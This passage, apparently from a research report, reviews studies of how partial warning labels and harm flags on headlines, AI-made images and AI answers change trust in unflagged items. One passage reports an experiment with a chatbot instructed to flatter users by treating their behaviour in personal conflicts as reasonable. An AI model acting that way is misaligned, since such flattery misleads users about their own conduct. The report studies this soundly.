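A more visible label is a plausible explanation for the larger effects in the second study by Pennycook and colleagues. In the first study, a small "Disputed" label lowered ratings of labelled false headlines by 15% in relative terms and raised ratings of unlabelled false ones by 4%. With the red stamp in the second study, the figures were 46% and 21%, and twice as many participants reported inferring something from a missing label. But the second study also had a different question, different participants, a higher share of labelled headlines and an explanation of the labels, so the stamp may not account for all of the difference.

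*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined data from 21 experiments on 14,133 Americans, in which a high proportion of the false posts carried labels. On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. The "Disputed" label was therefore weaker than average, and the red stamp was stronger. If the implied truth effect grows with the warning effect, a typical label would produce an implied truth effect between those of these two labels. An earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), also concluded that the benefit depends on how a platform implements its labels and on what it labels.

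Even among the participants who distrusted fact-checkers most, labels cut belief in the labelled headlines by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy brief on the same experiments, lists possible reasons, including that these people trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose which headlines to check. Someone who thinks that way would believe a label but learn little from its absence, so the warning effect could be large and the implied truth effect close to zero. The figures from the 21 experiments can't test this because they measure only the effect on labelled headlines.

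The share of false items that carry a label doesn't explain the pattern. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, 50% of false items were labelled, and a reader who knew the mix of headlines should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled one was true from 50% to 67%. In the experiments by Clayton and colleagues and Altay and colleagues, 67% were labelled, and the estimate should have risen from 33% to 60%. In the second study by Pennycook and colleagues, 75% were labelled, and the estimate should have risen from 50% to 80%. By this calculation, Clayton and colleagues should have seen a larger effect than Pennycook and colleagues did in their first study, but there is no sign of one.

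But only participants in the study with the red stamps learned what share had been checked, and the others had to guess. A high share can also work against the effect. Clayton and colleagues labelled four of nine headlines, and a feed with warnings on nearly half its items may look untrustworthy. None of these experiments varied the share while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how the share changes the effect. This matters for AI products, where flags are usually much rarer.

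Labels may also affect belief and sharing differently. In their first study, Pennycook and colleagues asked about both and found only tiny, non-significant changes in sharing, though participants had just rated each headline's accuracy, which may have affected their answers. In the second study, they asked only about sharing and found large changes. The researchers suggest that people who share news think about their reputation as well as the truth, and don't want friends to catch them passing on something false. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a notice period has no audience, so any effect of concern for reputation shouldn't carry over. But the tenant may act on the answer, and none of these experiments measured anything like that. The choice of outcome also doesn't explain the null result of Altay and colleagues, who measured both belief and sharing.

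### Replications and live platforms

Direct replications with news are scarce. In 2026, *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* still relied on the 2020 experiments by Pennycook and colleagues as evidence for the effect and for the finding that "verified" labels counter it. It also noted that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to what happens when fact-checkers confirm true statements.

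Community notes are corrections that users of a platform such as X write and that appear under misleading posts. They should be a good way to study partial labelling, since most misleading posts presumably never get one, but research has concentrated on the posts that do. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note cut the subsequent growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes conflicting results from one group of researchers, who first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61% and later found no effect on engagement.

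There seems to be no published test of whether notes on some posts make people believe or share posts without notes more. Comparing retweets between posts can't answer this. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that posts that notes label as misleading get 37% fewer retweets than posts deemed not misleading. Part of that gap could come from people sharing the second group more, rather than sharing the first group less, and part of it surely reflects what the posts are about. To separate these effects, a platform would have to show notes to some users and hide them from others, then compare how the two groups treat posts without notes.

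Most of this research used labels from people, whereas harm flags usually come from software. Horne's *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* compared warnings attributed to fact-checkers, the platform, other users and AI in an experiment with 2,049 people. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI warnings did so by modestly more than the rest. Readers of news therefore don't seem to discount a warning because it comes from a machine. Whether a missing warning from a machine raises their trust as much as a missing warning from a person probably depends on how much they think the machine has checked.

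## How viewers respond when only some AI-made images are labelled

Many social media platforms label some of the AI-made pictures that people post as "AI-generated" but miss many others. The label shows how a picture was made, but not whether the post is true, since a news site can illustrate a true story with an AI-made picture and a hoaxer can put a false caption under a real photograph. When a label is missing, viewers may mistake an AI-made picture for a real photograph, and they may also believe the claim beside it. Only the second mistake has a close counterpart in chatbots, because AI writes all of a chatbot's answers and the flags concern falsehood or danger.

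In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked early on whether labelling some media would have an "implied un-manipulated effect", leading viewers to assume that unlabelled media hasn't been manipulated. Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect, after the implied truth effect in news.

### How many AI images go unlabelled

China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (content that could pass for real) to disclose it visibly, and AI providers to add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. The European Commission says systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

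These laws still leave many images unlabelled. The EU's disclosure rule exempts people acting in a personal capacity, which could cover a large share of social media users. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, mostly on subjects such as war and elections. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified carried a platform's AI label. In September, they made pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to the same platforms. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, and the share labelled ranged from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X.

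The upload test was fairly easy, since 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free tools could detect. A hoaxer can strip some of these marks by taking a screenshot, so the images that platforms miss may be more deceptive than the ones they catch. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open, so someone scrolling past wouldn't see them.

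### Viewers treat origin labels as evidence about truth

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about origin with labels about harm. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. Some saw it without a label. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". Among the labels, only the difference between "AI-generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on willingness to share, whereas the other labels reduced it.

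Participants also said that the origin labels helped them judge whether the content was true. In the second experiment, they rated "AI-generated" 0.21 standard deviations more helpful for this than a label stating that the image could mislead people. They may have reasoned that an AI-generated picture of an event is poor evidence that the event happened. This reasoning makes sense for the hoaxes in this study, but it would be a mistake to doubt a true story because its illustration is AI-made.

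People make a similar inference about text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons that participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by people. The effect was a third the size of the effect of a "False" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

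An origin label therefore works like a weak harm flag, which makes these experiments relevant to harm flags. But Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person only one post, so they couldn't measure how a label affects people's judgments of the posts around it. They raised the possibility of an implied authenticity effect and left others to test it.

### A small rise for unlabelled images

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested how viewers respond when only some AI-made images are labelled. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts each. Six posts had real news photographs, and six had AI-made or altered images that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, the researchers labelled three of the six fakes, chosen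 at random for each participant, as either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the pictured event had really happened, on a scale the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

Both labels lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much. The increase was small, though somewhat larger than the 0.011 that Pennycook and colleagues found using headlines and small "Disputed" labels.

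Some of the rise was justified. With three fakes labelled, six of the nine remaining images were real, so a viewer who knew the mix should have raised the chance that an unlabelled image was real from 50% to 67%. The participants didn't know the mix, and their ratings aren't strictly probabilities, but the ratings rose by only about a ninth of that amount. As in the experiments on silence, people seem to have inferred too little from the absence of a label.

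The estimate may also include an effect of the order in which participants saw the images. The researchers counted an unlabelled image as exposed only if the participant had already seen a label, so that images seen before any label would not dilute the effect. But this meant that exposed images came later in the survey on average. If participants became more trusting as the survey went on, the estimated effect of the labels would include some of that change.

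The similar results for "AI-generated" and "Misleading" are less informative about harm flags than they look, because the small print under "Misleading" also stated that the post contained AI-generated media. Both groups therefore learned the image's origin. The researchers also pooled the two groups when they measured the effect on unlabelled images, so the study can't show whether a warning about harm raises trust in unmarked items more than a statement of origin does. Nor can it separate trust in the picture from belief in the claim, because the researchers asked viewers whether the event had happened.

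*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* distinguishes perceived authenticity from belief. In two experiments, 11,044 people judged political news posts, and partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The paper's abstract doesn't mention any rise in belief for unlabelled posts. Labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. This is by far the largest of the studies on partial labelling, and its results make it less likely that the rise in the smaller German study was due to chance.

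### False claims beside real photographs

The experiment in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* is more directly about belief in claims. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each saw 24 news-like posts and answered a yes-or-no question about each claim. The posts were divided into four equal sets, which paired true or false claims with AI-made images or real photographs. One group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI-made image. For the third group, two of the six posts in each set were labelled wrongly, so four of the 12 AI-made images had no label and four of the 12 real photographs had one.

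The researchers had three rival hypotheses about what labels would do. The context-label hypothesis was that seeing labels makes people think harder about whether any post is true, so they judge all posts more accurately. The image-label hypothesis was that people think harder only about posts with labelled images. The rely-on-label hypothesis was that people use the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true.

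If labels made people think harder, they should believe more of the true claims with labelled images, and if people used labels as a shortcut, they should believe fewer. The table shows the approximate difference in belief between the two groups that saw labels, taken together, and the group that saw none.

| | AI-made image | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | down 5 points | no clear change |
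| False claim | down 3 points | up 3 points |

(Percentage points, calculated from the odds ratios in the paper's statistical model for a typical participant and post.)

This pattern mostly fits the rely-on-label hypothesis. Participants believed fewer claims with AI-made images, whether the claims were true or false, and more false claims with real photographs. The hypothesis also predicts more belief in true claims with real photographs, but that belief did not rise. Overall, participants became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

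The three-point rise for false claims with real photographs is small, but it is as large as the labels' benefit for false claims with AI-made images. The rise was unjustified because half the claims were true whether the image was real or AI-made, so a missing label gave no information about whether a claim was true. In the German experiment, by contrast, the unlabelled images were more likely to show real events.

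Even when a third of the labels were wrong, participants still judged claims with AI-made images according to whether a label was present. They also weren't good at noticing the errors. In the group with wrong labels, 72% said they had noticed AI-made images without a label, but so did 67% of the group in which every AI-made image was labelled. Most participants predicted that people would lose trust in a labelling system if they became aware of its mistakes, but users who can't spot the mistakes have little reason to lose trust.

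The paper offers two explanations for why belief in false claims with real photographs rose. People may have misunderstood the label and expected the platform to label every false claim, which would be an implied truth effect. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to the dangers of AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

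Either mechanism could affect a chatbot whose flagger catches invented facts but misses outdated ones. A tenant might assume the flagger checks for both, or might watch for invented facts and forget that an answer can be out of date. The photograph experiment is a fair analogy because its labels did not cover false claims with real photographs.

### Weaker effects with text

Altay and Gilardi found no spillover to unlabelled items in their experiments with headlines, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. The paper suggests that text and images may affect people differently. The spillover may also have been too small to detect, because an "AI-generated" label on a headline has only a small direct effect. The effect on unlabelled items was about a fifth of the label's direct effect in the German experiment, and about a third in the news experiments by Pennycook and colleagues.

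With longer texts, an origin label may have no direct effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave people messages about public policies and attributed them to an expert AI model or a human expert, or left them unattributed. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw an attribution believed it, yet it made no significant difference to their views, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it. If labels don't change how people respond to the messages that carry them, they are unlikely to affect responses to unlabelled messages.

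Another experiment, this one with text, found that labels could have the opposite of their intended effect. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes a study in which 433 people rated posts about food safety and disease, formatted like those on the Chinese platform Weibo. An "AI-generated" label lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones. One guess is that some readers may regard AI as an objective source on scientific matters.

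These studies tested labels that state a text's origin, which leave readers to decide whether AI involvement makes the text less reliable. A flag that calls an AI answer false is much clearer and, judging by the stronger effect of Altay and Gilardi's "False" label, probably affects the items around it more than an origin label does. Incomplete flags on AI answers could therefore do more harm than these studies' results for text suggest.

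### AI images that the labels missed

Partial labelling would do the most harm if it made people believe the fakes it misses. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for a general rise in trust in unlabelled content.

Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled real photographs and unlabelled fakes separately. Ratings of the photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, while ratings of the fakes rose by 0.011, which was not. The study didn't show that the two rises differ, because the estimated difference between them was 0.012 with a standard error of 0.013. Ratings of the fakes may have risen as much as those of the photographs, or not at all, so the results don't establish that labels help people trust real images without also making them trust unlabelled fakes.

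Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, studied AI images that go unlabelled. In their first experiment, labels on political images made people think that humans were less involved in making them, whether or not the images were AI-made, but did not affect whether people believed what the images showed. A follow-up tested whether seeing labelled AI images made people think that later, unlabelled AI images were human-made. The total effect was close to zero.

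Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Labels on some AI images implied that the unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made people more sceptical of images in general. That is plausible, and the general warnings in the news experiments had a similar effect on true headlines. However, estimating separate effects usually takes stronger assumptions than measuring their total, so the near-zero total is the firmer finding. If the explanation is right, the balance could change in a product where flags are rare or users have stopped paying attention to them, because users might become less sceptical but still assume that unflagged items are safe.

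In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, only two-thirds of the AI-made images shown to the third group had labels. This group rejected fewer false claims with AI-made images than the correctly labelled group did, and the paper concludes that people are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI images when other images have labels. However, the third group saw fewer warnings, so it would have done worse even if a missing label had no effect. To show an implied truth effect, the researchers would need to compare responses to the unlabelled AI-made images with responses to the same images in the group that saw no labels, and their main analyses don't do this.

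The fakes in the German experiment also weren't very convincing. Without a label, they averaged a rating of 0.27, compared with 0.63 for the real photographs, and the most believable fake scored 0.39. Many viewers probably doubted them for other reasons, such as an unlikely event or a badly drawn flag, and a missing label can't do much to reassure someone who has already spotted a fake.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, cite a large study in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-made faces from photographs. In their own laboratory experiment, 30 people glanced at labelled faces more often and more briefly than at unlabelled ones, but did not look at them for longer overall. Labels therefore seem to affect how people inspect a picture, though this small experiment can't show whether people check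 a fake less carefully because it has no label.

When a harm flag misses a bad chatbot answer, the fault is usually hard to spot, as it is in a convincing AI-made face but not in the picture of Mike Tyson. If a chatbot gives the wrong notice period for a tenancy, the sentence reads exactly like one with the right period. The rise of 0.011 for fairly obvious fakes may therefore understate the effect on missed answers. The rise for fakes that viewers can't tell from photographs would be a better guide, but none of these experiments measured it separately.

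## How people treat what an automatic checker leaves unmarked

A missing flag on an AI answer may reassure people more than a missing label on a headline or image does, because an automatic flagger can screen every answer. No published study seems to have isolated the implied truth effect for harm flags on AI answers.

Some existing studies come close to testing how people treat unmarked AI answers when a checker misses errors. They either marked AI answers but included few or no missed errors, or included missed errors in other material, such as code, translations and mammograms.

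### Inference and attention

A missing mark can lead someone to overlook an error in two ways. The user may infer from the missing flag that a check has cleared the answer. Or the user may focus on the marked parts and put less effort into the rest, without forming any view about it. For example, a tenant who gets a long answer with two highlighted sentences may look up those two and then run out of time. If asked, the tenant might well say that the other sentences could be wrong too.

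In the headline and image experiments, participants had to judge every item, so a label on one item couldn't make them skip the next. The experiments mostly measured what participants inferred from a missing label. In everyday use, people choose what to check, so flags could lead them to skip checking unflagged items, a harm that belief ratings don't capture.

Moving attention to flagged answers is often sensible, though. In the running example of 1,000 answers, suppose a user has time to check 105 of them, and that a check always reveals any harm. Random checks would find 10 or 11 of the 100 harmful answers, while checking the 105 flagged answers would find 60. The user would miss all 40 harmful answers that weren't flagged, but random checks would have found only about 4 of those. Checking only flagged answers is worse for someone who would otherwise have checked everything, such as an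 editor or a doctor, because that person might have found most of the 40.

### Marked AI answers

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to choose, from each of three pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. Another saw red highlights on measurements to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less as it wrote them. A third group saw the red highlights and also green ones on the remaining measurements. The researchers set up the tool to be mostly right about the first two pairs but usually wrong about the third, with the wrong figure in red. For the third pair, 26% of the group without highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights alone and 58% of those who saw both colours.

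The marks clearly helped when they flagged the error, but the experiment did not test errors they missed. The first two pairs offer a weak test of whether people relax when nothing is red. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues reported that people without highlights made 2.3 searches per pair and both groups with highlights made 2.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with both colours also took slightly longer than the group without highlights, so the green marks, which worked as pass marks, didn't make people hurry. However, participants had probably seen few red marks by then, so they could have inferred little from an answer without red.

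People also did little checking even without highlights. Of the 19 people without highlights who asked the tool for the whole comparison at once, only two asked a meaningful follow-up question about the second pair, where the answer was right, and only two about the third, where it was wrong. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 23 people asked a single question about the hardest pair, got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. If casual users accept almost everything anyway, a missing flag can hardly make them check less, though it might still make them more confident.

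*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing missed errors. Americans in the study saw 40 political headlines, half of them false, and one group also saw ChatGPT's fact-check below each one. ChatGPT judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false and was unsure about the other two. Belief in those two was 9 percentage points higher in the group that saw the fact-checks than in a group that saw none (95% confidence interval 2 to 16). Among participants asked about sharing instead, willingness to share those two was 10 points higher with the fact-checks.

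This resembles an implied truth effect, since people became more likely to believe false headlines that the checker had not marked as false. But participants saw a reply that expressed uncertainty, whereas users see no message when a flag is missing. Many of ChatGPT's unsure replies also described the story as possible, which alone could have made a headline more believable.

Inference doesn't explain the pattern well either. ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines, so 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. A participant who had inferred this should have believed all 15 more, but the researchers report no significant rise for the 13 true ones. Only two false headlines got an unsure reply, so the result may depend on those particular stories.

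*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a notice that chatbot answers might contain inaccurate information. Each of the 419 participants read 18 answers, 12 of which contained invented material. About half the participants saw the notice with every answer, so the study did not test how flagging some answers affects trust in the rest. The notice lowered accuracy ratings for the invented answers but had no significant effect on ratings for the genuine ones.

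The notice was the same on every answer, so it couldn't show participants which answers were wrong. It may have worked by making them read more critically. The effect was small, however, and participants saw the notice in a single session that took most of them about 16 minutes. People who see it every day may stop paying attention to it.

### Marked code and translations

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers fix three pieces of faulty AI-written code. Each programmer worked on one piece without highlights, one with highlights on the parts to which the AI had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the parts that earlier programmers had most often changed. In one of the tasks, the highlights based on earlier programmers' edits marked only a stray "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test available to the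 programmers, but the code still failed in one unusual case, which the highlights did not indicate.

Three of the nine programmers who had edit-based highlights made this mistake, as did three of the ten with probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. These numbers are far too small to show a difference. The programmers who made the mistake with edit-based highlights submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without highlights. The researchers mention this as a possible sign of overreliance. But everyone could run the tests, and passing them gave programmers in all three groups a reason to stop checking.

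When highlights were based on earlier edits, programmers changed the unhighlighted code about as often as they changed the same code without any highlights. The raw figures look like stronger evidence of neglect, because 87.1% of the unhighlighted code survived unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all the code in the condition without highlights. But the second figure includes the faulty parts that the highlights would have marked. The paper's overall survival rates imply that these parts made up about 23% of the code, and 53.5% of them survived when nothing was highlighted. The other 77% must then also have survived at a rate of about 87%, because 0.23 × 53.5 + 0.77 × 87 is about 79.3.

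In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 professional translators, whose job is to check everything. They corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, with twelve working into Italian and twelve into Dutch. In each language, three translators worked without highlights, and the other nine were split evenly among three kinds of highlight. One kind marked passages that at least two of three other translators had changed, another came from a model trained to find errors, and the third marked passages where the translation system was uncertain. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and a missing "no".

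Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error and the trained model marked only 62% of them, yet translators corrected 60% with either type of highlight. If they had looked only at the marked text, those with the uncertainty highlights should have corrected many more errors. Perhaps highlights of any kind made translators more alert, but there were so few translators that individual differences could also explain the results.

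In four cases, a set of highlights missed a planted error in both languages, which allows a direct comparison.

| Planted error | Highlights that missed it | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acronym | Other translators' changes | 0% | 58% |
| The same wrong acronym | Trained model | 0% | 25% |
| Another wrong acronym | Trained model | 17% | 33% |
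| Added text | Trained model | 100% | 50% |

Every translator without highlights corrected the added text, but only half of those whose highlights missed it did. This is consistent with an attention effect. But corrections of the other errors went up, and each percentage comes from just six translators. The first acronym also appeared twice in the same passage, and some translators saw a highlight on the other occurrence, which may have helped them notice both.

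The researchers also recorded how much text translators changed outside the highlights. Dutch translators with highlights changed 5% to 11% of the unmarked text, depending on the material and the kind of highlight, while those without highlights changed 8% to 17% of the same text. Italian translators with highlights changed more of the unmarked text than those without, 5% to 18% compared with 2% to 7%.

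The apparent neglect of unmarked text in the Dutch figures depends heavily on one translator. Of the three Dutch translators who worked without highlights, this one changed 32% of the text in the social media posts, while the others changed 7% and 18%. When the researchers compared translators who worked at similar speeds, the drop in changes to unmarked text appeared only in this translator's speed group. Translators also alter wording that was already acceptable, so a change isn't always a correction.

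Some translators said they had ignored the highlights and checked each sentence because the highlights had missed errors. They could do this because they had the original text. A chatbot user with no source to compare an answer with may never find out that the flagger missed something.

### When stated trust and behaviour differ

What people say about a checker may not predict how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but had no significant effect on how right they felt they had been (a fall of 0.08 standard deviations) or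 on their intention to repair the relationship (a rise of 0.06). A stronger banner, which added that such flattery can harm relationships and well-being, was no more effective.

The paper's explanation is that a warning affects people's deliberate judgments of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and validated. Neither banner made people feel less understood. If this explanation is right, the result may not fully apply to errors such as a wrong date or an invented court case, which users can reject without giving up a flattering view of themselves.

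The gap between trust and influence is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. People's sense of being right fell by 0.08, close to the 0.11 fall in their trust in the chatbot's performance, though only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the 0.08 fall extends to 0.19, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The banner may therefore have had a small but meaningful effect on how right people felt that the study couldn't confirm. Intentions are also only a rough guide to what people do after a quarrel.

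Highlights can also help people more than their ratings or comments reflect. In the car experiment, highlights more than doubled the share of people who chose the right car from the third pair, but people rated the tool's reliability about the same, at 4.1 out of 5 without highlights and 3.8 to 4.0 with them. Most translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues said that highlights did not influence their editing or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, yet the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors.

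People's confidence in a particular decision may be more informative than their trust in the system, but it can also mislead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of reducing overreliance on language models. A disclaimer was the only one with which the model's advice raised people's confidence significantly less when they were wrong to follow it than when they were right to. According to the paper, measures that work by changing users' confidence may leave it poorly matched to whether they should rely on the model.

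A company could therefore add flags, see no change in its trust survey and wrongly conclude that users treat unflagged answers as they did before.

### Cancers and spelling mistakes that software missed

The clearest evidence that people overlook what a checker misses comes from older programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. These programs examine every image and leave the decision to a person, much as a flagger does for AI answers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, had 20 professional readers examine 60 cases with such a program. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately chose them so that the program's output was wrong for half, an unusually high share. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without it.

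Readers with the program detected fewer cancers overall, and the difference was largest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly. Readers with the program caught about 21% of the cancers it left unmarked, compared with about 46% for readers without it. The study did not assign readers at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. The program also performed much worse on these cases than in normal use, so readers who relied on it as usual would have relied on it too much.

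In *CAD in Mammography* (2008), Alberdi and colleagues used readers' reports from an earlier trial to see which features of each image they had noticed. Readers were less likely to detect signs of cancer that had no mark. This suggests that the marks affected what readers looked at as well as how they judged it, though readers might also have left out features they noticed but judged harmless.

An automatic checker may harm skilled people's performance the most. *How to Discriminate Between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial with 50 readers. The program slightly helped the 44 less discriminating readers with fairly easy cancers, most of which it had detected. But the six most discriminating readers' detection rate for difficult cancers was about 14 percentage points lower with the program than without it.

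Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern with spell-checkers. In *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, they had students proofread a business letter with or without Microsoft Word's checker. The letter said that a candidate named Bales "has proven himself in similar rolls". Word ignored "rolls", which should have been "roles", and wrongly suggested changing "has" to "have". The Associated Press reported early results from 33 students. Those with high verbal test scores made an average of 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores made about 12 without it and 17 with it.

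The checker therefore almost erased the advantage of the better proofreaders. These totals include correct words that students changed after a false flag, so they don't show how much of the damage came from missed errors. Still, they suggest that flags on AI answers could do more harm to an expert reviewer than to a casual user, because the expert would have caught more errors unaided.

### What eye movements and silent alarms reveal

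*When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) helps to distinguish failing to look at unmarked areas from inferring that they are clear. In this laboratory study, untrained volunteers searched noisy images for a target while researchers tracked their eyes. For some volunteers, a simulated checker marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. Volunteers with the checker performed better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than volunteers without it and looked at less of each image.

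In the second experiment, the marks indicated what an object was rather than where to look. They caused no significant loss for unmarked targets and brought no overall benefit. If the losses in the first experiment had come only from people believing that the checker had cleared unmarked objects, the second should have shown a similar loss. The difference therefore suggests that attention played a role, although a null result in a small experiment is weak evidence. Someone who trusts the checker may also look at less of an image because they infer that there is less reason to keep searching.

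If this pattern holds for AI answers, highlighting passages may draw attention away from the rest of the text, which a single flag on a whole answer doesn't do. But when someone has many answers to review, flags on whole answers can still draw attention away from the unflagged ones. A customer service agent with 50 AI-drafted replies to send might open the flagged ones and skim the others.

In research on alarms, Meyer's *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) drew a related distinction between compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, relaxing when it is silent. In a product with harm flags, compliance corresponds to the warning effect and reliance to the behavioural side of the implied truth effect, whether it comes from inference or attention.

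*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested how an automated aid's errors affect compliance, which means responding to its alarms, and reliance, which means taking its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while using the aid to monitor a simulated system for faults. When the aid tended to miss faults, the students relied less on its silence but still responded to its alarms. When it tended to give false alarms, they responded less to its alarms and also relied less on its silence.

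False flags could therefore reduce excess trust in unflagged answers, but only by making people doubt the flagger altogether, which would also weaken the warning effect. In the running example, 45 of the 105 flags are false, so a user who checked them would soon learn that flags are often wrong. The students could discover a missed fault because monitoring the system was part of their task, but a chatbot user may act on an answer the flagger missed and never learn that it was wrong. Users will probably learn about false flags much faster than about misses.

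### Why the remedy depends on the mechanism

If people trust unflagged answers because they infer safety from the missing flag, better information should help. A user who wrongly believes that a flagger catches 95% of harmful answers can correct that belief after reading that it catches 60%. A news experiment by Pennycook and colleagues fits this account. People became less willing to share unstamped headlines once "TRUE" stamps on other headlines made clear that nobody had verified the unstamped ones.

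Telling people how much a checker misses is less likely to help when the problem is attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who use automated aids and concluded that both experts and beginners miss problems that an aid doesn't point out, and that training and instructions don't prevent this. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of the automation, appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. A busy agent may know that the flagger misses 40% of harmful drafts and still read only the flagged ones.

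To help that agent, the company would have to change how the agent reviews drafts. It could have the agent read each draft before the flags appear, or add some randomly chosen unflagged drafts to the ones that need a full review. Both would use up some of the time that the flags were probably meant to save. These measures would do little for the tenant, who reads every answer but wrongly thinks the flagger checks whether legal deadlines are up to date.

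## How to measure what a flagger misses

A company will learn about many of its false flags from user complaints, but about few of its misses. Reading the flagged answers shows how often the flags are right, but to estimate coverage, somebody also has to read unflagged answers.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that a flagger classifies correctly, is a poor measure of what it misses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show why this matters in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. Because so few comments were toxic, a filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. The keyword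 filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

### Running an audit

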